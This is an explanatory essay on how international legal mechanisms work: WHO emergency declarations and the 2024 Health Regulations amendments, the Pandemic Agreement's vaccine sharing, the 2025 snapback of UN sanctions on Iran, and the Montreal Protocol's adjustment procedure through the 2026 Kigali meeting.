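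In 2026 countries again restricted travel against WHO's advice. On 17 May WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade over the Ebola epidemic, arguing that bans push people towards unmonitored crossings. Two days later Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry from the affected countries. Canada barred residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan for 90 days from 27 May, and the United States banned non-citizens who had been in any of the three, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). In July the United States also barred its own citizens in the DRC from commercial flights home until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, reports that Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the Bahamas also imposed restrictions. Uganda closed its border with the DRC.

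The European Union declined to impose similar restrictions, although the United States urged European governments to do so before the football World Cup. The Dutch airline KLM still cancelled flights to Uganda's main airport, because other countries' rules on recent travellers also applied to its crews.

These bans also weaken the incentive to report outbreaks. Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) reported that Tedros asked governments at the end of May to reconsider them because they could discourage openness about outbreaks. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries cut off its flights within days. A state that reports early can lose trade and tourism at once, while its neighbours get most of the benefit of the warning.

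### The pandemic emergency and the right to opt out

In June 2024 WHO's member states agreed on a package of amendments that created a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency. The Director-General must first find that there is an international emergency, and then decide whether it also meets four further conditions. The event must be a communicable disease that:

- has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
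- is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so; and
- requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

The "high risk" wording lets the Director-General declare an emergency before hospitals fill up. It also leaves a lot to judgement, since the text sets no minimum number of countries, cases or deaths.

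In the first real use of the definition, Tedros found in May 2026 that the Bundibugyo epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that he reached the same conclusion in August. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November, when the ordinary emergency was still in force. Pandemic emergency status depends on wide spread and disruption across several countries, so an epidemic can kill thousands of people in one country without qualifying.

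Most treaties bind a state only if it agrees to them, but WHO's constitution lets its assembly adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not reject them in time. The amendments became binding this way. The Director-General notified states of them on 19 September 2024. States had ten months to reject them or enter a reservation, and the amendments took effect twelve months after the notice, on 19 September 2025.

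Those deadlines used to be longer, at 18 months to object and 24 months until entry into force. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) traces the shorter timetable to a proposal from the United States, which wanted future amendments to take effect sooner. Four states rejected the shorter timetable, so the 2024 amendments took effect only in September 2026 for those of the four that accepted them.

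The United States then opted out a day before the shortened window closed. On 18 July 2025, its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced the rejection, saying that the amended rules would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. But the text defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. The rejection was still valid, because a state does not have to justify opting out.

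Ten other states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Seven of the eleven did so because their parliaments had to approve new international duties and could not do so within ten months. These governments expected to withdraw their rejections later. The opt-out method bound more than 180 states in a year, which would have been very unlikely under ordinary ratification. But it also led some willing governments to reject the amendments, and it left different versions of the Regulations in force for different countries. It isn't clear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a state that has never accepted the category.

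### Vaccine sharing that depends on a declaration

The new alert level matters more because of another treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's assembly adopted in May 2025 after rich countries had bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. Under Article 12, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return, participating drug companies share what they make from them.

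The companies' main duty takes effect only if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency. Each participating manufacturer must then give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests for that disease. The target is 20 per cent of its production as it is made. At least 10 per cent must be a donation, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices. The duty would bind only companies that choose to sign contracts with WHO in advance.

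None of this can happen yet. States cannot sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which is to contain the details, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Negotiators aimed to finish the annex for the assembly in May 2026, but on 20 July WHO (2026) announced that they had made progress and needed further talks. Habibi and colleagues warned in 2025 that the legal consequences of a pandemic emergency were still largely uncertain.

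The agreement uses the Regulations' definition of a pandemic emergency and relies on the Director-General to decide when one exists, so its parties do not have to argue separately about whether a pandemic has begun. This also means that the sharing duty would not have helped the DRC in 2026, even with the agreement in force, because Tedros never declared a pandemic emergency there.

### Whether the alarm comes too late

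Critics have long objected that the alarm encourages delay because it has only two settings. A committee that is worried but not certain has to choose between a full emergency and no official alarm, and in January 2020 several members opposed declaring an emergency. Adding a pandemic emergency does not help, because it is a level above the existing alarm. During the negotiations, member states considered and rejected a lower-level "early action alert".

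The record partly supports the critics. Two of the three Ebola declarations took more than four months. An intermediate level of alert might have let the 2019 committee express its alarm without triggering the border closures it feared, but governments that close borders against advice might well do so at that level too.

The speed of the 2026 declaration suggests that the lower alert level would not fix the biggest delay, because that delay came before anyone had detected the outbreak. Tedros declared the emergency 12 days after the first alert and two days after laboratory confirmation. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported that in August he still described the epidemic as "far from being under control" and said that it had had "a big head start". The earliest known patient had fallen ill on 24 April, three weeks before anyone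 identified the virus, and others had doubtless gone unnoticed. The DRC's health minister, Roger Kamba, also blamed the early symptoms of Bundibugyo, which are less distinctive, so infected people stay in their communities for longer.

Defenders of the system point out that one named person can declare an emergency without a vote. In July 2022, Tedros declared mpox an emergency even though nine members of the committee opposed a declaration and only six supported it. In 2026 he declared an emergency without waiting for a committee. A council that needed a majority, or the consent of the affected state, would probably have decided against a declaration in 2022 and would have been slower in 2026.

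Concentrating the decision in one person does not guarantee speed, however. The same Director-General deferred to a split committee in January 2020. His predecessor, Margaret Chan, declared the West African Ebola emergency more than four months after Guinea's first report. Senior WHO officials had worried that a declaration might anger the affected governments or look like a "hostile act", according to emails the Associated Press obtained in 2015. The Regulations set no deadline for the Director-General's decision and let nobody else declare an emergency, so if he hesitates, none is declared.

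Tedros could overrule the mpox committee partly because declaring an emergency had few legal consequences. The declaration did not require any state to spend money, close a factory or hand over anything of value. Under the Pandemic Agreement, a declaration by the head of the WHO would commit up to a fifth of participating companies' output of a vaccine during a shortage, so governments and manufacturers would have much stronger reasons to press him to wait.

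## How UN sanctions on Iran were restored without a vote to restore them

Every government must apply UN sanctions, but under a 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, one dissatisfied government could start the process of restoring sanctions on Iran. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China opposed them.

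### Why the drafters reversed the vote

The Security Council has 15 members and can impose sanctions only if at least nine vote in favour and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) uses its veto. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, which came to include wide sanctions. In July 2015 the permanent members, Germany and the European Union reached a deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. For example, it could hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, with enrichment capped at 3.67 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium.

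The relief had to be reversible in case Iran broke the deal. If the Council had simply lifted the sanctions, it would have needed a new resolution to restore them, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Suspending the sanctions for a few months at a time would have let any Western permanent member end the relief by vetoing the next renewal, without alleging a breach. Iran would then have had little reason to dismantle its centrifuges.

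Under paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), a complaint leads to a vote on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief, rather than one to restore the sanctions. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the six old resolutions apply again under paragraph 12, as they did before the deal. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the draft, and Russia and China cannot make it pass by voting for it. Abstentions also help restore the sanctions, because the draft still needs nine votes in favour.

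Russia and China both voted for this arrangement, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, drew attention to snapback, while the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, spoke of "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements. Ten years later, the two sides argued over whether a complaint had to go through this dispute-resolution process before it reached the Council.

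The deal was a political arrangement, not a treaty, so the legal duty came from the resolution. The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, so from 2015 they all had a dormant obligation to reapply the sanctions if the procedure ran its course. Paragraph 27 of the resolution says that the deal's provisions set no precedent for other states or for international law. Governments can still copy the voting method, though they cannot cite the deal's terms as general rules.

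### The steps and the time limits

Paragraph 36 of the deal sets out a process for settling disputes. Paragraph 37 and the resolution govern what happens once a complaint reaches the Council.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The Joint Commission, made up of the deal's participants | 15 days, or longer by consensus |
| Review | Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both in parallel | 15 days; ministers can extend theirs by consensus |
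| Last attempt | The Joint Commission, which considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| Notification | The complaining state, which writes to the Security Council | None |
| Draft to continue the relief | Any Council member, or the Council's president if none does so | 10 days after notification for members |
| Vote | The Security Council | 30 days after notification |
| Default outcome | Nobody needs to act | Sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day |

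The dispute process therefore takes up to 35 days unless the participants extend it by consensus, so the accused state cannot extend it alone. Each side appoints one member of the three-member advisory board, and the third is independent, but the board's opinion is not binding.

A participant that is still dissatisfied may stop performing its own commitments, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) explains, and may also notify the Council. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that notification is optional. A government can therefore threaten to notify the Council without doing so.

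The trigger is a participant state's notification that it believes an issue amounts to "significant non-performance" of the deal. Neither text defines that phrase, and nobody else has to agree, so the complaining state decides whether the trigger is met. By contrast, the sanctions had ended only when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken a specified list of steps.

Only a state can notify the Security Council, so the European Union cannot, even though it is a participant. Iran could in theory notify too, but the result would be sanctions on Iran. Its practical remedy for other participants' breaches was to stop meeting its own commitments.

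During the 30 days, the notifying state can stop the process by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved. That gives it considerable bargaining power, since the accused country has a fixed deadline for satisfying it. The resolution also partly protects companies that signed contracts with Iran while the relief was in force. Restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to those contracts, provided that the work is consistent with the deal and with both the old and new resolutions.

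### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, even though it had left the deal.

The resolution's wording gave the attempt some support. Paragraph 10 names the United States in its list of "JCPOA participants", and no paragraph removes a state from that list if it leaves the deal. But other Council members widely dismissed the attempt, arguing that the United States was no longer a participant, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

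On a literal reading, the sanctions should have returned 30 days after the American notification, because the Council never adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. In practice they stayed lifted, because most governments did not accept that the United States was entitled to start the process. The resolution names nobody to settle that question.

### The European notice of August 2025

France, Germany and Britain (the E3) had started the deal's dispute process in January 2020 but held back from notifying the Council. By 2025 they were running out of time, because resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect. Snapback would then no longer be possible, and the Iranian nuclear issue would leave the Council's agenda. Under paragraph 9, the resolution would not expire if the sanctions had already returned. Delay therefore helped Iran only until someone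 notified the Council, after which further delay would help bring the sanctions back.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, which let the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency. In a letter of 8 August, the E3 (2025) said they were prepared to trigger snapback if Iran had not agreed to a diplomatic solution by the end of the month. They offered to extend the resolution for a limited time if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not accept the offer.

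The E3 also wanted to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency. A notice in late August left enough time for that. If the E3 had instead begun a new round of dispute settlement on 28 August and used the full 35 days before notifying the Council, the sanctions could not have returned until about 1 November, two weeks after the resolution expired. The E3 therefore had to rely on the complaint from 2020.

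The three foreign ministers sent the notice on 28 August, and their envoys at the UN submitted it with their *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025). Each government acted "individually", presumably so that a successful challenge to one notice would not invalidate the other two.

Most of the evidence came from IAEA reports that compared Iran's programme with the deal's numerical limits. By May 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which the ministers said had no credible civilian use. By the agency's measure, the 60 per cent material was more than nine times the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear weapon. Iran had also resumed enrichment at Fordow, where the deal prohibited it, and installed advanced centrifuges beyond the permitted limits.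 It no longer let the agency carry out the inspections agreed in 2015.

The ministers also cited some much smaller breaches. In February 2020, Iran held 132.7 tonnes of heavy water, which is used in some reactors, when the limit was 130. The text does not define "significant", so a government could have given notice over that breach alone. The E3's case was strong because an independent agency had measured far more serious breaches over several years.

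### The votes of September 2025

On 8 September South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted the draft to continue the relief but delayed the vote while talks went on. The next day Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume cooperation, but the agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could have verified within the 30 days that Iran was carrying it out. The agreement did not satisfy the E3.

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour. Nine members voted against: Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia and the United States. Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto.

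Nine votes are also what the Council needs to impose new sanctions, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed them. In this case, snapback gave a majority the result that a veto would otherwise have blocked. The sanctions would still have returned if 14 members had voted to keep the relief and the United States alone had vetoed the draft.

Russia and China then tried to postpone the outcome with a resolution they had drafted to extend the deal and resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026. Russia's first version would have barred the Council from any substantive discussion of the deal during the extension. According to Security Council Report, several members objected that this would prevent the E3 from using snapback, and the sponsors removed the clause. Western governments still opposed the draft because it demanded nothing from Iran in return. It failed on 26 September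 by the same margin, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records.

The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, according to a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. That was midnight GMT, the start of 28 September, so accounts give both dates. Daily Excelsior's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline* reported that the restored measures included an arms embargo, limits on missile development, asset freezes and travel bans. The measures also banned all uranium enrichment by Iran, which the 2015 deal had allowed within limits.

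### Whether the notice was valid

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the sanctions never legally returned. Their argument runs as follows:

- Only a participant in the deal can trigger snapback.
- The E3 broke their own commitments and so lost the rights of participants.
- A complaint must go through the deal's dispute process before it reaches the Council, and the E3's complaint did not.
- The notice was therefore void, and resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 with the sanctions still lifted.

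Nobody disputes that only participants in the 2015 nuclear deal can give notice. To show that the notice from France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) was invalid, Russia, China and Iran need to establish either that the E3 were no longer participants or that the E3 skipped a required step.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued in July 2025 that the E3 had forfeited their status through "flagrant violations". Iran complained that the E3 had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits after the United States left, and had kept some of their own sanctions. In a statement circulated at the UN (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*), the Russian Foreign Ministry added that European governments had gone along with American restrictions it called illegal. The E3 replied that they had stayed in the deal and kept their commitments. They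 had also set up a channel, INSTEX, to support trade with Iran.

The claim that the E3 lost their status is weak. No clause in the resolution takes participant status away from a government that breaks the deal, and the E3, unlike the United States, had never announced that they were leaving. If an alleged breach were enough, an accused state could disable the procedure by making accusations of its own. But the complaint about sanctions has some merit. Further European sanctions were due to end in October 2023, and European governments kept them, citing Iran's non-compliance. Under paragraph 36, a participant may stop performing its commitments once the dispute process has failed to resolve its complaint. The E3 can rely on this defence only if they had completed that process.

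The Russian statement claimed that the dispute process had never been activated and that the Joint Commission had never met to consider the complaint of January 2020. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) also argued that the notice contravened the dispute process. The E3 replied that the deal's coordinator, Josep Borrell, had acknowledged their complaint on the day they made it, 14 January 2020. The Joint Commission met on 26 February as a follow-up and again in September and December, and foreign ministers discussed the matter on 21 December. Negotiations then continued into 2022, far beyond the dispute process's 35 days.

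Britain also argued that none of these steps was strictly necessary. Its ambassador told the Council that the resolution requires only that a participant give notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance. The wording of the resolution's paragraph 11 supports this. Paragraph 37 of the deal, which the Council endorsed, also requires the notice to describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process, but that is still less than proving that every stage ended.

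The Europeans have the better case on the text, but the record from 2020 doesn't fully settle the matter. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* says the talks were extended indefinitely on 4 February 2020, and Security Council Report says the E3 suspended the process. Russia can reasonably argue that a stage with no end date never ended. Its stronger claim, that the process never began, is hard to reconcile with Borrell's acknowledgement.

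The deal provides no court to rule on any of this. Most Council members have treated the notice as valid, and France says the UN Secretary-General has acknowledged the restoration. According to the United Nations, Russia and China tried to keep the Iran sanctions off the Council's agenda at a meeting in 2026 but lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The vote was procedural, so no permanent member could veto it.

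### Legal restoration and enforcement

After the vote in September 2025, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told RFE/RL (2025) that snapback would have no impact if nobody enforced the sanctions. He would judge its success by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts that had once monitored the sanctions. So far they have not, and by that measure snapback has failed.

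The restored resolutions formally brought back the 1737 Committee, which consists of the Council's members and oversees the sanctions, and an independent panel of experts, which investigates violations and reports to the Council. Reuters' Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had no members during its first year because the Council must agree on appointments by consensus.

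The committee has also struggled. Britain told the Council in March 2026 that the committee must report to it at least every 90 days (United Nations). The United States complained that two members were blocking the report. Russia and China had declared that month that the Council could not re-establish the committee or the panel (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). In September, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council, the two countries opposed a new push to reactivate the committee (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

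The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, unlike the committee's, which had no end date. On 17 September the United States proposed a resolution to renew it. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reported that Russia told the Council that resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, so the meeting had no legal basis. France replied that snapback had restored the resolution under which the panel operated. The United States said it would now focus on appointing a chair for the committee and updating the list of people and companies under sanctions.

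The vetoes did not lift the sanctions. In the majority's view, every UN member still has a legal duty to apply them, and governments that accept this can freeze assets and stop shipments without a panel of UN experts. But Russia and China deny that the duty exists, and without a panel, no UN experts are documenting what other countries sell to Iran. The sanctions had not made Iran comply by the September session, when Britain told the Council that Iran was accelerating enrichment and keeping inspectors out.

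The outcomes of 2025 and 2026 differed because a different side needed the Council to adopt a resolution. In 2025 Russia and China needed one and could not get it. In 2026 the governments that wanted monitoring needed one, and two vetoes blocked it. Resolution 2231 had made the sanctions return automatically but left the panel dependent on ordinary Council decisions. It could have provided for the panel to continue until the Council voted to end it. Even then, Russia and China could have kept the panel empty by refusing to agree on its members, unless the resolution had also let someone else appoint them.

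## How the Montreal Protocol tightens limits without new ratifications

Snapback could restore only sanctions that the Security Council had written years earlier. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its parties set stricter limits than those they ratified. The new limits bind every party, including any that voted against them, so a state that joins accepts limits that have not yet been set.

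The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s scientists discovered that some manufactured chemicals destroy ozone. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. The Montreal Protocol limits how much of these chemicals each country may produce and consume, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It has 198 parties, including every country.

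The limits apply to groups of chemicals, and each chemical counts according to how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6, so a country that makes 1,000 tonnes of each has a calculated production of 1,600 tonnes. Industry can choose which chemicals in a group to give up first.

### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the limits on substances that the Protocol already lists, and no government has to ratify it. To add a new substance, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

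The parties used both methods at their London meeting in 1990. They tightened the limits on the five CFCs in the original treaty by adjustment, and they used an amendment to add ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. A government that did nothing after the meeting still had to meet the new limits on the original five, but it had no duty to limit carbon tetrachloride until it ratified the amendment. Once a government has ratified an amendment, later adjustments can tighten the limits on the added substances too.

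Governments cannot opt out of an adjustment, though they can opt out of changes to the International Health Regulations. The Protocol also forbids reservations. A government that cannot accept a new limit can only withdraw from the whole treaty, with a year's notice.

### From proposal to binding limit

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure:

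1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The depositary, who is the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties of the decision.
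5. The decision takes effect six months after that notice, unless the decision itself sets a different date.

If 110 developing countries and 40 rich countries vote, the proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from rich ones. Twenty rich countries could block it even if every developing country voted in favour.

The original rule favoured the biggest users of the chemicals, because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The London *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* replaced that condition with the separate majorities, which gave developing countries as a group the power to block a proposal.

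Under the standard time limits, an adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to legal effect. The parties can shorten the second six-month period, which reduces the minimum to slightly over six months. But they normally meet only once a year, so a proposal that misses the deadline by a week is delayed until the next meeting and takes about two years in all. Any party can request an extraordinary meeting, but a third of the parties must support the request within six months.

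### A review, not an event, starts the process

Under Article 6, the parties must review the limits at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts, who report within a year. Three panels now do this work, covering the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals.

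The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments, but Article 2(9) provides only that they "may decide" to make one. The trigger is a calendar date, not a scientific finding, so even if the panels reported that ozone was disappearing twice as fast as expected, no limit would change until the parties agreed to change it.

Reviews can also end with no change. In July 2025 delegates considered a small allowance that will let developing countries keep servicing old cooling equipment with ozone-depleting refrigerants from 2030 to 2040. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), they kept the allowance as it was and concluded that they did not need a formal decision.

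If the parties cannot agree, the existing schedule continues. Most schedules already contain future cuts, so reluctant governments gain less from a deadlock than it may seem. The 1987 text went further with its last CFC cut, to 50 per cent of the 1986 level, which would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. As with snapback, those who wanted to avoid the burden had to gather the votes.

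### How CFC limits fell from half to zero

The parties never used that clause, because they twice replaced the CFC schedule with a stricter one. The table shows the limits for developed countries.

| Meeting | CFC consumption allowed each year, as a share of the 1986 level | Limit for 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 80% |
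| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 50% |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero |

Before the London meeting, the scientific panel's 1989 assessment concluded that chlorine and bromine from manufactured chemicals were the main cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica. It also found that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. Halving CFC use therefore could not repair the damage, and in London the parties agreed for the first time to end CFC use altogether. The resulting schedule, partly reprinted in a compendium by the US Marine Mammal Commission, included a cut to 50 per cent from 1995.

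The next assessment, in 1991, found significant ozone loss outside the polar regions in spring and summer as well as winter. People were losing protection in the months when they spend more time in the sun. In Copenhagen the parties made the end date four years earlier. The first new limit applied in January 1994, only 13 months after the meeting.

After the end date, the parties could still permit CFC uses that they agreed were essential, and factories could still make limited amounts for developing countries, which had an extra ten years to comply. Those ten years ran from the London schedule, not the faster Copenhagen one, so developing countries had to stop using CFCs in 2010.

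The parties later used the same procedure for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from 1995, set 2010 as the phase-out date for developed countries. Two years later, another adjustment moved the date to 2005.

A 2007 adjustment sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs and had replaced them in many uses. Developing countries had been due to freeze their consumption in 2016 and end it in 2040. The new schedule moved the freeze to 2013, at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels, and required cuts to 90 per cent of that average from 2015, 65 per cent from 2020 and 32.5 per cent from 2025. Consumption must end in 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing equipment. Developed countries had to cut to 25 per cent of their baseline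 from 2010 and stop in 2020, with a smaller servicing allowance for another ten years.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018. The 2018 adjustment relaxed the rules slightly by letting countries use their remaining HCFC allowances for fire protection equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and the treatment of burns, as well as for cooling equipment.

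### Why governments accepted tighter limits

Industry found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, and the largest producer, the American company DuPont, came to support an end to CFCs. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. Once a company has invested in replacements, a stricter limit helps it by closing the market to competitors who still sell the cheaper original.

For developing countries, money mattered as much as technology. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of complying. Neither China nor India was on the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's list of parties in early 1990, and both joined after the London meeting. The treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this funding. A developing country that cannot comply because funding or technology transfer is inadequate can notify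 the secretariat, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have considered the matter.

The Protocol's trade rules penalized states that stayed outside it. Parties had to ban imports of the original CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The rules apply separately to each substance, so a state that belongs to the Protocol but has rejected the limits on one chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical, though it can be exempted if the parties find that it complies with the limits anyway. Parties can also lose trade rights through non-compliance. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had taken that step.

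### Can later decisions bind a state that never ratified them?

Some lawyers object that a legislature should not be bound by rules that foreign governments write after it has approved a treaty. Defenders of the procedure can reply that each legislature approved Article 2(9) along with the rest of the treaty. The power it gives away is also narrow, since the parties can use it to change limits on listed substances but not to add new substances.

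The D.C. Circuit, a U.S. federal appeals court, considered a related question in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case, brought by the environmental group NRDC, concerned exemptions from the 2005 ban on methyl bromide. The treaty allows these exemptions for uses that the parties agree are critical.

In March 2004 the parties let the United States use 8,942 tonnes for critical purposes in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be new supply, and the rest was to come from existing stocks. The parties had also decided that governments should authorise new supply only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although the evidence suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the whole allocation. NRDC argued that the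 EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore American law.

The court rejected that argument, holding that the decisions were international political commitments, which federal courts could not enforce. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), published a week later, noted that this suggestion had drawn much interest from legal commentators.

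The ruling left open whether adjustments bind the United States, because it concerned decisions about the conditions for critical-use exemptions, which both NRDC and the EPA agreed were not adjustments. The treaty describes adjustments as "binding on all Parties" but does not say this of the exemption decisions. Congress had also defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments once the parties adopt them, but amendments only once they enter into force. The court's constitutional concern could in principle extend to adjustments, since Congress accepted them before it knew what they would contain.

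Congress has not always let the parties tighten US limits so freely. After the parties moved the methyl bromide deadline to 2005, Congress told the EPA to follow the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the parties had later chosen an earlier deadline, the EPA could not have enforced it under that provision, though the United States would still have had an international duty to meet it.

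### Hydrofluorocarbons and the 2026 meeting in Kigali

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Industry adopted them to replace CFCs and HCFCs, so the Protocol's success increased demand for them. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. The treaty did not list HFCs, so the parties could not limit them by adjustment. They negotiated for seven years before adopting an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

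The Kigali Amendment entered into force in January 2019. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include the United States, China and India. Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Libya were among the 22 that had not. Trade restrictions on states that reject the HFC limits are due to start in 2033.

The amendment divides countries into four groups, each with its own baseline.

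| Group | Limit in November 2026, as a share of baseline | Next step | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 60% | 30% from 2029 | 15% from 2036 |
| A few developed countries with a later start | 65% | 30% from 2029 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 100% | 90% from 2029 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Gulf states and others with a later start | None yet | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

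Almost all parties have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year. The secretariat expects the schedule to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The parties returned to Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 and adopted 22 decisions. The Ozone Secretariat mentions no change to the HFC schedule in its account of the meeting. The main result was an agreement on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. allAfrica reported that the technology and economics panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion. Some donors had argued in July that such estimates were too high and that overestimates had left large sums unspent. If the panel was right, though, the shortfall will make it harder to persuade developing countries to accept faster cuts.

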